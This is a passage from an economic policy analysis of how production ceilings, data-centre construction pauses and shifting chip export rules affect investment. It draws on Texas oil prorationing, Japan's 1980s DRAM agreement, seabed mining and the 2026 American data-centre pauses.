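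Mining at these depths also remains difficult. By 1982 engineers had processed nodules only in pilot plants. The state-owned China Minmetals planned to test a nodule-collecting vehicle in October 2025, but rough seas damaged it before it reached the seabed, and the company postponed the trial for a year. Another Chinese contractor postponed its test to 2026 because it was so complex.

Environmental opposition has become important more recently. Alberts and Alegría count 46 countries that want to slow or stop the industry. Supporters of a pause first want a better scientific understanding of deep-sea ecosystems, and proof that mining would do no irreversible harm and would benefit people broadly. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, as cited in Jamaica Gleaner's *Deep-sea mining and the risks beneath the surface* (2026), says that insurers representing about 60 per cent of global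 insurance support a pause, a moratorium or a ban. A mining company without insurance would find it very hard to borrow.

The Policy Center for the New South's *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea at Forty* (2024) argues that environmental concern has done much to keep the seabed unmined. That may be true of the past few years, but it can't explain why companies stopped in the early 1980s or why so few started again in the fifteen years after 1994.

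Companies also still don't know what rules they would mine under, which gives them a good reason to wait. The 1994 agreement lets a country whose company wants to mine demand that the Authority finish its regulations within two years. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made this demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023 without any regulations. The Authority's council met again in March 2026 and left payments, liability and compensation for environmental damage unresolved, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026).

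The United States now offers a faster route. Since April 2025, at least seven companies have applied for American permission to explore or mine the international seabed. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that The Metals Company, the Canadian firm furthest along, expects an answer by mid-December. Its shares rose 13 per cent on the news, which suggests that investors care about permission.

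Investors showed less interest in November 2026, when Washington auctioned seabed leases in its own waters off American Samoa. The winner paid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Two companies turned up, but only one bid, and it paid the minimum price (Van Dyke 2026, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*). The government had set no ceiling on output and asked for royalties of only 2 per cent in the first five years of production. However, the nodules there appear to contain less metal than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and geologists have taken very few samples.

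The seabed record gives little support to the claim that a ceiling on output stops a new industry from starting. The ceiling allowed for several large mines, and companies built none even after governments removed it. The American objection is stronger against the treaty as a whole, because compulsory sharing of technology and the power to change the rules later would have threatened even the first mine. The comparison with AI chips is limited, though, because nobody could show that a seabed mine would make money. AI chips already make a great deal, so a ceiling on them would affect output immediately.

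### Oil allowances and needless wells

Texas imposed its ceiling on an oil industry that was already producing far too much. An oil field often lies under land with many owners, and American law gave the oil to whoever brought it up. An owner who waited lost oil to the neighbours, so everyone drilled and pumped as fast as they could.

A prospector struck oil in East Texas in October 1930, and within a year the field was producing about a million barrels a day, more than a third of the country's output. The price fell from about a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents. Fast pumping also left oil in the ground, because it used up the underground pressure that pushes oil towards the wells.

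The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, tried to limit production, but many owners ignored it. In August 1931 the governor sent the National Guard to shut down the field. The following year the legislature allowed the commission to hold output to what buyers wanted at the going price. In 1935 Congress made the limits much easier to enforce by banning interstate shipments of oil produced above them.

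Each month, the commission estimated how much Texas oil the market would take and divided that amount among the wells, a system known as prorationing. It exempted wells that could produce only a few barrels a day, so the cuts fell on the more productive wells. In 1962 it limited the non-exempt wells to 27 per cent of their basic allowance, or about eight days' output a month.

Because the commission set an allowance for each well, an owner who wanted to sell more oil had to drill another well. Suppose a well could produce 200 barrels a day but has an allowance of 20. A second well beside it lets the owner sell another 20 barrels a day, which the first well could have produced. If each barrel earns $2 after running costs, the second well earns $14,600 a year without increasing what the field can produce.

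To see how far this goes, take a field with a ceiling of 10,000 barrels a day, worth $7.3 million a year at $2 a barrel. Twenty wells could produce all of it. Each well costs $73,000 a year, including interest and wear, and the commission divides the ceiling equally among the wells. If there are *n* owners and each drills as many wells as pays best, given what the others drill, the total is:

$$W = \frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{7{,}300{,}000}{73{,}000}$$

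A single owner has no rivals to take oil from and drills only the 20 that the field needs.

| Owners | Wells | Yearly cost of wells | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $1.5 million | $5.8 million |
| 2 | 50 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| 5 | 80 | $5.8 million | $1.5 million |
| 20 | 95 | $6.9 million | $0.4 million |

With 20 owners, the ceiling still keeps the price up, but the owners spend almost all of the extra profit competing for shares of it. Most of that money goes to drilling companies and steel pipe makers.

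The production ceiling in the East Texas field ended the race to pump oil, but owners kept racing to drill. The field eventually had more than 30,000 wells on about 140,000 acres, or one for every 4.6 acres. At one well per 40 acres, a common spacing in later American fields, it would have had about 3,500. The allowances were not the only cause of the extra wells. Owners had rushed to drill before the commission took control, and the commission allowed thousands of exceptions to its spacing rules so that people with small plots could drill.

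The commission later tied allowances more closely to each well's depth and the land it drained, which reduced the waste. The owners of a field could also have agreed to run it as one business, as in the table's top row, but Texas never made them do so. Small owners often did better from an allowance per well than they would have from a share based on their land.

The ceiling did not drive investment out of American oil. Companies drilled more than 55,000 wells across the country in 1956, a record that stood until about 1980. Generous tax breaks encouraged them, and so did oil prices, which the commission had made far steadier than in 1931.

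Texas lost some business to places without production limits. Illinois refused to restrict its producers, and its output rose from about 5 million barrels in 1936 to nearly 150 million in 1940. New methods of finding oil caused much of that boom, but Illinois companies also sold their oil at a price supported by other states' limits. After the Second World War, cheap oil from Venezuela and the Middle East became a larger threat, and in 1959 President Eisenhower limited imports to protect the system.

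The US government gave the import rights to refiners for free, including inland refiners that had never imported oil. The inland refiners swapped theirs with refiners on the coast, and by the late 1960s the right to import a barrel was worth more than a dollar, which a refiner could earn without investing in anything.

By the early 1970s demand had caught up with what Texas could produce, and in the spring of 1972 the commission let wells run at their full allowance. The ceiling remained in law but had no further effect. Before then, it had left the United States with idle wells that could replace lost imports in an emergency, as they did in 1967. That reserve was gone when Arab producers stopped selling to the United States in 1973.

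### Japan's limits on memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's working memory, and today's high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips. By 1986 Japanese companies made about four-fifths of the world's DRAM. Prices had collapsed the year before, and most American producers, including Intel, had stopped making it. Micron and other American companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home.

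The two governments settled the dispute in September 1986. Washington suspended the dumping cases, and Japanese companies agreed not to sell in the United States below a minimum price. The US Commerce Department calculated that price for each company every quarter, from the company's own costs plus 8 per cent profit. Japan also promised to monitor prices in other countries, so that companies could not sell the cheap chips there instead. In a side letter, it acknowledged an American hope that foreign companies would supply a fifth of Japan's chip market within five years.

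A minimum price is hard to keep while factories make more than buyers want at that price. Chips soon reached dealers in other parts of Asia at lower prices. In early 1987 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) therefore urged chip makers to cut production of 256-kilobit DRAMs, the main type at the time. The companies mostly followed this "guidance", which was not a legal quota, though the ministry also approved their exports.

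It did not satisfy the United States, which in April 1987 put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers and power tools. The European Community, by contrast, objected because its computer makers were paying more. In 1988 a panel of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, ruled that Japan's measures amounted to an illegal export restriction even though they were not legally binding.

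DRAM prices normally fall every year as production improves. In 1988 the price of the 256-kilobit chip rose instead, and buyers without long-term contracts paid far more than those who had them. Japanese companies, which had lost heavily in the slump, made large profits.

Economists disagree about how much of the shortage the guidance caused. MITI relaxed it later in 1987, before the worst of the shortage, and demand for personal computers was booming. Companies were struggling to produce the next generation of chips in volume, and the yen had risen sharply, which raised Japanese costs in dollars. But a factory takes a year or more to build and equip, so restraint in 1987 could still have reduced supply in 1988. The guidance probably contributed to the shortage but wasn't its main cause.

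American computer makers bore much of the cost of higher chip prices. A personal computer with one megabyte of memory needed 36 of the 256-kilobit chips, including four for detecting errors, so each extra dollar on the price of a chip added $36 to the cost of the machine. Apple raised its prices in September 1988. It had also stocked up on memory when prices peaked, and its profits fell early the next year when it used those chips in its products.

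In the first months, memory chips cost less in the rest of Asia than in the United States. Some American companies avoided the minimum price by buying chips in Asia, fitting them to circuit boards there and importing the finished boards. An agreement designed to protect American chipmakers therefore moved some American board assembly abroad. In 1989 the heads of the big computer companies set up the Computer Systems Policy Project, which later fought the encryption controls, partly to gain more influence over such deals. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices.

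High prices brought few American companies back into DRAMs. Texas Instruments and Micron, which had stayed, became profitable again. In 1989 seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, announced a joint venture called U.S. Memories to build a large new factory. The venture collapsed within months because prices had begun to fall and most computer makers would not promise to buy its chips. Investors in the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine later had the same problem.

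The main beneficiaries outside Japan were Korean companies. Samsung had begun making DRAMs in 1983, using a design licensed from Micron, and lost money for several years. The agreement did not cover Korean producers, so as prices rose, Samsung could sell as much as it could make, with no minimum price. It invested its 1988 profits in newer chips and became the world's largest DRAM maker in 1992. Samsung had rich sister companies and government support, and had kept building factories during the slump, so it might well have succeeded anyway, but the high prices made that easier and faster.

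SK hynix, now Samsung's main rival in high-bandwidth memory, also began in 1983, as the chip business of Hyundai.

### How coverage and rights decided the result

All three ceilings left some producers free to expand. A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the ceiling covers a share *s* of world supply and cuts the covered producers' output by a fraction *x*. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers want ε per cent less and the uncovered producers supply η per cent more. The price then rises by about:

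$$p = \frac{s\,x}{\varepsilon + (1-s)\,\eta}$$

Take a cut of 10 per cent, with ε at 0.5 and η at 1.

| Share of supply covered | Rise in price | Revenue of covered producers | Output of other producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | +8% | None exist |
| 80% | 11% | No change | +11% |
| 30% | 2.5% | −8% | +2.5% |

Producers under a ceiling gain only when it covers nearly all producers. Japan's companies had about four-fifths of the DRAM market, which put them close to the middle row, where the capped companies sell less without losing revenue and their rivals grow. Seabed miners would have been closer to the bottom row. Indonesia's mines on land have since met much of the growth in nickel demand that the 1982 formula would have split between land and seabed mines.

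Incomplete coverage weakens a ceiling more over time, because η is small at first and grows as outsiders build factories or find oil fields. A ceiling can therefore affect the price for a year or two and then lose that effect, while the producers it covers have permanently lost customers. Texas delayed this decline for decades because other American states also limited output and the federal government kept foreign oil out.

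How governments handed out production rights mattered as much as the size of the ceiling. In Texas, a company gained a larger share by drilling, so the ceiling increased investment, but much of it went into wells that added no oil. In Japan, MITI in effect restrained the existing producers and asked for nothing in return, so they kept the extra profit and could invest it as they liked. Under the 1986 agreement, they had no reason to build unneeded factories, while their Korean rivals had good reason to add useful capacity.

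Japan's guidance is the most likely of the three to have reduced investment, though only among the companies it restrained and for a year or two. The seabed ceiling may have slightly discouraged companies that low prices were already driving away.

If regulators gave each factory a fixed allowance of AI chips, they would repeat the mistake Texas made with oil, because companies would build extra factories to get more allowances. Allowances based on past production would avoid this but favour established companies. An auction would avoid both problems.

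## Pauses on building data centres

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres, and a few years later developers were building them across the border in Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator has turned away most new data centres around Dublin since late 2021. In 2026 several American states and hundreds of towns and counties declared pauses. These limits have delayed some projects and moved others, but there is little sign that they have reduced total investment, mainly because they seldom apply to projects already under way. They are much more likely to affect data centres planned for 2028 and later.

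### Singapore and Johor

Singapore has little land and burns imported gas for almost all of its electricity. Data centres used about 7 per cent of that electricity in 2020. The government began refusing new data centres in 2019 and lifted the pause in January 2022.

Data centres kept opening during the pause. Officials had approved 14 on state industrial land in the five years before January 2022, with room for 768 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Most of those approvals probably came before the pause, and a large data centre takes two years or more to build.

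| | Singapore | Johor, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | Several hundred MW | Almost none |
| 2021 | About 1,000 MW | About 10 MW |
| 2024 | More than 1,400 MW | More than 1,300 MW, much of it unfinished |

The last row overstates Johor's capacity relative to Singapore's, because the Singapore figure covers only working data centres. Even so, a state with almost no data centres had attracted plans for nearly as much capacity as Singapore had built in decades.

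Some of this was Singapore's own demand. The Singaporean internet company Sea became the first tenant of a large data-centre park at Kulai in Johor, from which data reaches Singapore in about a thousandth of a second. But Johor also had cheap land and power, and the AI boom arrived soon after the pause ended. American export rules gave Chinese companies a further reason to rent there. The pause probably does more to explain why the first developers chose Johor than how large the boom there became.

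Singapore reopened slowly. In 2023 it allocated about 80 MW among four operators, on condition that they met a strict efficiency standard, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more. Neighbouring Johor, meanwhile, became more selective. By late 2024 a state committee had rejected nearly 30 per cent of applications, partly to protect water and power supplies, so Johor's willingness to take projects that Singapore cannot accommodate also has limits.

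### Dublin's grid limits

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to consider, before connecting a data centre, whether the area was short of power and whether the data centre could generate its own. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, then said it was unlikely to connect any more data centres around Dublin before 2028. Almost all of the country's data centres are there.

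Ireland's statistics office publishes how much electricity data centres use, which shows what happened next.

| Year | Electricity used by data centres | Share of national use | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 GWh | 5% | 140 MW |
| 2021 | 4,000 GWh | 14% | 460 MW |
| 2023 | 6,300 GWh | 21% | 720 MW |
| 2024 | 7,000 GWh | 22% | 800 MW |

Data centres' electricity use grew by about 22 per cent a year in the six years before the limits and 20 per cent a year in the three years after. EirGrid had already signed connection agreements for far more power than data centres were using, and owners kept filling their buildings. Growth slowed to 10 per cent in 2024, which may be the first visible effect of the limits.

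Some developers tried to avoid the limits by applying for gas connections so that they could generate their own electricity. Others also had trouble getting planning permission. In 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for a new data centre, citing the lack of grid capacity. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the old approach with a rule that lets new data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. It is too early to tell what effect this has had.

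Investment in Europe has shifted north. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), which summarises a market report by the research firm datacenterHawk, gives the Nordic countries 49 per cent of the capacity leased in Europe in the first nine months of 2026, and the five traditional hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) 23 per cent. Dublin's rules can explain only part of the shift. Amsterdam also had a pause in 2019–20, the other hubs are short of power as well, and the Nordic countries have cheap hydroelectricity, which would have attracted AI data centres anyway.

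### The American pauses of 2026

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's agencies to stop issuing environmental permits for a year to data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more, enough power for somewhat fewer than 40,000 H100s. The order was the first statewide pause in the country. According to the law firm Linklaters, data centres needing nearly 12,000 MW were waiting for grid connections in the state in May. New York City's demand peaks at about 10,000 MW.

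Developers worried more about the precedent than about New York itself. In *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that if a state as large as New York could pause permits, companies had to assume it could happen anywhere.

The next pause was in Texas, which has far more data centres on the way. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the state's main grid while its operator, ERCOT, audited the queue. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay a fifth of the capacity planned in the United States. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, including those that would generate their own power.

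The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit after the freeze apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT's hold on new connections remains until it finishes the audit, with reports due by 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, has promised a new pause from 19 January, when she takes office, until the legislature passes protections for residents.

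Local governments had acted earlier and in larger numbers. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, and Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that most of these pauses were meant to give officials time to write standards. Some limits are permanent. In June 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a ban, the first that American voters had approved, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States*, reported that Bloomberg Economics counted 46 local measures that passed or were on track to pass in November, at least 17 of them outright bans on large data centres.

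Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has ordered or promised a pause, and those states hold 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity. The count comes from *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres by satellite. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and in the Texas power company Vistra both fell about 19 per cent within days of the election. An event study could not separate the effect of the promised pauses from the election's other effects.

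### Why most pauses miss the projects under way

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, checked the pauses against the records of thousands of projects, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The firm expects 38 GW of new American data centres to open in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2026. Developers had already started constructing the buildings for 22 GW of that, and most of the other 16 GW was financed, with site work under way.

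Areas with pauses contained about 21 GW of planned capacity, but SemiAnalysis expected only 2.3 GW of it to open late. Local pauses accounted for 1.5 GW of the delayed capacity and New York's order for 0.8 GW. The 2.3 GW is all in three projects and equals about 6 per cent of the capacity that should open in 2027.

A pause usually stops officials from accepting new applications but leaves existing approvals in place. To delay a project, it must cover that plot of land and still be in force when the developer needs the permit. The developer must have no way round it and no other problem that would delay the project for longer, such as a lawsuit or a late transformer. Few cases meet all these conditions. Michigan had 45 local pauses but almost no planned capacity that they could delay. In Brownsville, Texas, a city pause did not apply to a planned SpaceX data centre because the city had removed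 the land from its limits. The pause that worked was in a Pennsylvania township, which acted before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the special permission it needed. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an earlier article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), described a similar pattern in the spring. Maine came close to enacting the first statewide ban before its governor vetoed the bill, but developers had planned less than 5 MW of data centres there.

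SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and has argued for months that people exaggerate the delays, so a second measure is useful. Cleanview records the month when foundations and steel first appear in satellite images.

| Period in 2026 | Capacity on which construction began |
|---|---|
| April–June | 11.7 GW (record) |
| July–September | 8.4 GW |
| October alone | 4.6 GW |

The 28 per cent fall over the summer may not have been an effect of the pauses. October was the second-busiest month on record, although the Texas permit freeze was in force throughout. One of the month's largest new buildings, at 450 MW, was in Abilene, Texas. The freeze applied to new permits, and this project evidently already had the ones it needed. A few very large buildings can also shift these totals, as three of them made up more than a third of October's capacity.

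The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out the Texas permit freeze and cannot include data centres that the pauses deterred companies from proposing. Archie Hall of *The Economist*, who visited Michigan and Ohio, thought that deterring new projects was the larger risk, though he guessed that it would affect where companies build more than whether they build.

Other forecasts of the harm differ widely. According to Wilden's *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026), the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity was at new risk after the election. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a renewed Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. Orennia counted all planned capacity in places where the rules might change, while Rystad, an energy research firm, counted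 only capacity that it expected companies to build and that a pause would delay.

Rystad's figure depends on how quickly agencies clear the backlog after the pause. If they took six to eight months rather than two, the delayed capacity would rise to about 7 GW. Extending the pause for another year would delay more than 10 GW, and the country would end 2029 with about 170 GW of data centres instead of 177. These forecasts don't show whether a pause leads to cancelled projects, because Rystad assumes that developers still build every delayed project.

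### Where the $260 billion comes from

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap, reported on 6 October that more than $260 billion of data centre projects had been cancelled in 2026. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the figure covers projects cancelled after sustained local opposition, and that about half of the value was lost between July and September. Heatmap thinks the total is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their expected cost. The total also leaves out some of the projects stalled by the pauses in Texas and New York.

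Other trackers arrive at different sums.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | At least $260 billion | Cancellations after sustained opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | About $130 billion | The same |
| Relae | July–September | $64 billion | 16 projects stopped by community opposition |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | $130 billion | 75 projects blocked or delayed |
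| Data Center Watch | April–June | $68 billion | 45 projects blocked or delayed |

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks down Relae's 16 projects. Local governments formally refused seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. So even among projects that opponents defeated, bans caused only a quarter of the cancellations. The Data Center Watch figures come from *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These figures are higher than Heatmap's for the first half of the year because they include delays.

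Heatmap's $260 billion and SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW can both be right because they measure different things. Heatmap added up the announced cost of projects that opponents had defeated, most of which were at an early stage. SemiAnalysis measured how much capacity a pause would delay. A data centre that loses a zoning vote in 2026, before its developer has ordered equipment, would have opened in 2028 or later, and a careful forecaster might never have counted on it.

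The $260 billion would pay for at most 10 GW of capacity, a small share of the roughly 300 GW that developers have announced for 2027–30. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, and developers started 38 GW in the latest twelve months, so a gigawatt costs at least $26 billion. If some of the announced costs leave out the chips, which cost more than the building, the lost capacity could be two or three times as large.

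Developers also propose more data centres than they intend to build. If a company applies in three counties to build one $15 billion campus and two refuse, a tracker would record $30 billion of cancellations even though the company builds the campus in the third. Texas law now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, which suggests that such requests were common. The connection queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the chairman of the state's utility commission said that much of it would never materialise. Rystad expects only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced nationally for 2027–30 to open in those years. Many projects would have failed even without opposition.

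This explanation can be overstated. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros found one large, well-funded project, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, that local opposition had helped to delay badly. In March 2026 the state refused to let a gas pipeline cross its land and postponed its decision on the air permits, partly because of about 7,000 public comments. Oracle told investors in June to expect the first deliveries in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis does not expect the campus to have power until 2029.

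### Delay, relocation at home and relocation abroad

| Effect | Clearest case | What happens to total investment |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | NorthPoint in Pennsylvania | The same amount, later |
| Relocation within the country | American developers that withdraw and apply elsewhere | About the same, in friendlier places |
| Relocation abroad | Singapore to Johor | Falls in one country and rises in another |

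The cost of a delay depends on when it comes. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) estimates that a year's wait costs a developer less than $1 million per MW before construction, but $8.4 million to $14.7 million per MW once the chips have arrived and the site has no power. For a 100 MW data centre, that is less than $100 million against roughly $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. Most pauses come early, when delay costs less. An early pause does little damage to a company, and a company that has spent little can also easily give up or, if it still expects to build, wait for the rules.

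Developers seem to move projects routinely within the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before the vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite a public refusal, and then apply in a friendlier county or on land with fewer approval steps. Large companies buy land in several places for this reason. Nieboer estimates that developers already hold enough land for 272 GW. He expects opposition to lengthen the queue of proposals, because a company that needs five sites will apply for more if it expects more refusals. Cancellations could then rise along with construction.

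American companies have shown little sign of moving abroad. According to InfoCom, data-centre customers leased a record 13.5 GW in North America between July and September, compared with 3.4 GW in Asia and the Pacific and 1.1 GW in Europe. Three of the world's four busiest markets were in Texas, where new grid connections had stopped in early August. Customers had probably negotiated many of these leases earlier, but they signed them while the state was holding up new projects.

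Developers may also respond by rushing to get in before a pause starts. *Texas Restarts Data Center Permitting*, from the energy newsletter The Crude Life, reports Cleanview's estimate that Texas could approve 6 to 10 GW of gas power for data centres before Hinojosa takes office. Rystad points out that some developers now have a reason to file for land-clearing permits before they are ready to build. The promise of a pause in January can therefore increase investment beforehand.

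### What a national pause would change

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to pause data centre construction across the United States. Some senior Democrats have since backed the idea. The bank Morgan Stanley expected in August that the federal government would not impose a pause, partly because it would weaken the country's position against China, according to Fortune (2026).

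A national pause would prevent developers' easiest response, applying in another county or state. They could still go abroad, but the rest of the world has much less room for their projects than Malaysia had for Singapore's. Customers leased about 4.7 GW outside North America in the third quarter. If only a third of North American leasing moved abroad, developers there would have to supply almost twice that amount. They could not do that quickly, so most of the affected projects would probably be delayed or cancelled in the first few years.

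China would not be well placed to take the business. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who opposes a pause, told Long and Webb that it would "hand AI over to China". Chinese developers have enough electricity but are short of chips, and American export controls would still stop them from buying most of the chips that American data centres no longer needed. It is reasonable to worry that China could gain ground because American developers had slowed down, but that would not mean investment had moved to China.

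Even a national pause would take time to reduce construction if it spared projects already under way, as most local pauses do. Cleanview counts 58 GW under construction, nearly as much as the 65 GW now operating and equal to about a year and a half of new starts at the recent rate. Chip makers can now sell everything they make, but a long pause would eventually reduce their sales because customers would run out of places to install the chips.

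If many countries paused data centre construction together, developers could no longer relocate abroad and would have a stronger reason to get more out of the buildings they already have. Replacing old chips with new ones that do twice as much work for the same electricity would double a data centre's computing power without a new permit. A coordinated pause would therefore slow the growth of compute less than it slowed construction, and some of the money meant for new sites would go into chips.

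### Why projects for 2028 and later are more exposed

A large data centre can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, so most of those due in 2027 already have their permits. Rystad estimates that developers have started about half of the capacity planned for 2027–28, and that 16 per cent of the planned capacity it expects companies to build still needs approval. Zeitlin reports that the research firm Modo Energy counts 25 GW under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits and 90 GW that companies have only announced or studied. Hinojosa has said that her pause would apply to new permits, so it would not affect projects that are under construction or already have permits, but it would stop much of the 90 GW.

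Lasting rules may matter more to later projects than temporary pauses. Utilities increasingly ask data centres to sign long contracts and put up money in advance. In Virginia, customers who sign contracts from January will have to commit for 14 years and provide security of up to $1.5 million per MW, or $750 million for a 500 MW campus. Rystad Energy expects such terms to weigh most on speculative developers, who must commit to years of payments before they have a customer. Large technology companies can afford the security more easily. If a rule applied these terms nationwide, developers could not avoid them by moving to another state, or wait for them to end as they could with a pause.

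## How changing rules affect investment

Economists have found that uncertainty about policy reduces business investment, usually by a few per cent, even when the rules stay the same. A data-centre developer in Virginia can budget for a 14-year contract and a known deposit, but not for a rule that officials may tighten, suspend or abandon within the year. American chip rules are a more severe case, because Washington has changed its policy on them nearly every year since 2022. Nvidia and its American customers kept expanding throughout. But within days of the latest change, lenders held back billions of dollars from data-centre companies in South-East Asia, which depend on loans and Chinese tenants.

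### What economists have measured

Economists cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they use proxies. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared this index with the accounts of listed American companies. When the index doubled, the average company's investment rate fell by about 8.7 per cent relative to its usual level. Companies with assets that are hard to resell cut investment more, as the value-of-waiting model predicts.

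A recession could produce the same pattern, because newspapers would report more uncertainty while companies invested less. Gulen and Ion therefore removed the part of the American index that moved together with Canada's. The two economies rise and fall together but have different governments, so what was left should mostly reflect American policy. The link with investment was still there, though this method can't remove every other cause.

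*Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) has a cleaner design because it studies a case in which the threat of higher tariffs ended while the tariffs themselves stayed almost the same. For two decades, Chinese goods faced America's ordinary low tariffs, but the president had to renew the arrangement every year and Congress could vote to block him. Without renewal, the average tariff would have jumped from about 4 per cent to about 31 per cent. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the United States made the low tariffs permanent. Exports grew fastest for the products with the largest threatened increase, and Handley and Limão estimate that the end of the threat explains more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. They inferred investment from exports, reasoning that a company must spend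 money before it can enter a foreign market.

In *The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2020) searched transcripts of companies' earnings calls for mentions of uncertain trade policy. They found that the more often a company's managers mentioned it, the less the company went on to invest. They estimate that the uncertainty of 2018, when the United States began its tariff dispute with China, lowered American business investment by about 1 to 2 per cent. Tariffs also rose that year, which makes the effect of uncertainty hard to separate from the effect of the tariffs themselves.

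An effect of that size would not be visible in the AI industry, where Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year. Spending on AI data centres kept rising even when trade-policy uncertainty reached a record in the spring of 2025. None of these studies compares an uncertain rule with a strict one. Handley and Limão's study comes closest, because the exporters in it behaved as if a low tariff that might rise were already higher.

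### Four years of chip rules

| Date | Change | Time to adjust | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips sold to China | Two weeks | Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed under the limits |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to those slower chips | A month on paper, none for Nvidia | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| January 2025 | Licences for advanced chips worldwide | Four months | Officials dropped the rule days before companies had to comply |
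| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | None | Officials relented in July |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on listed companies extended to their subsidiaries | Almost none | Officials suspended the rule for a year |
| January 2026 | H200 licences for China considered case by case | Not needed | Approvals for nearly 900,000 chips by May |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting computing power to Chinese companies | Three days, or 90 for existing data centres | Lenders paused |

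Published limits help a company plan only if officials keep to them, and Nvidia has twice lost sales of chips it designed to fit such limits. According to Reuters, officials tightened the limits in 2023 partly to catch products that chip designers had made to fall just below the earlier ones. The H20 complied with the 2023 limits, but in 2025 the government stopped its sale by writing to Nvidia, without changing the published limits.

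The worldwide rule of January 2025 gave the longest notice but never took effect. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a system that favoured 18 countries and set national allocations for certain buyers elsewhere. Anyone who spent four months preparing for it wasted the effort. Officials then worked on a replacement for eighteen months. One draft would have made foreign buyers invest in American AI infrastructure before they could buy advanced chips, in effect doubling the cost of a large cluster abroad. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026, as *US abandons controversial AI chip rule demanding foreign investment* (2026) reported. A company planning a data centre in Europe or the Gulf that winter might have ended up buying freely, competing for a national quota or paying for a second site in America.

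Diplomacy also changes the rules. BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries on 30 September 2025. By 10 November it had suspended the change until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Beijing, according to the Federal Register (2025). Companies trying to predict the rule therefore had to predict the outcome of the trade talks.

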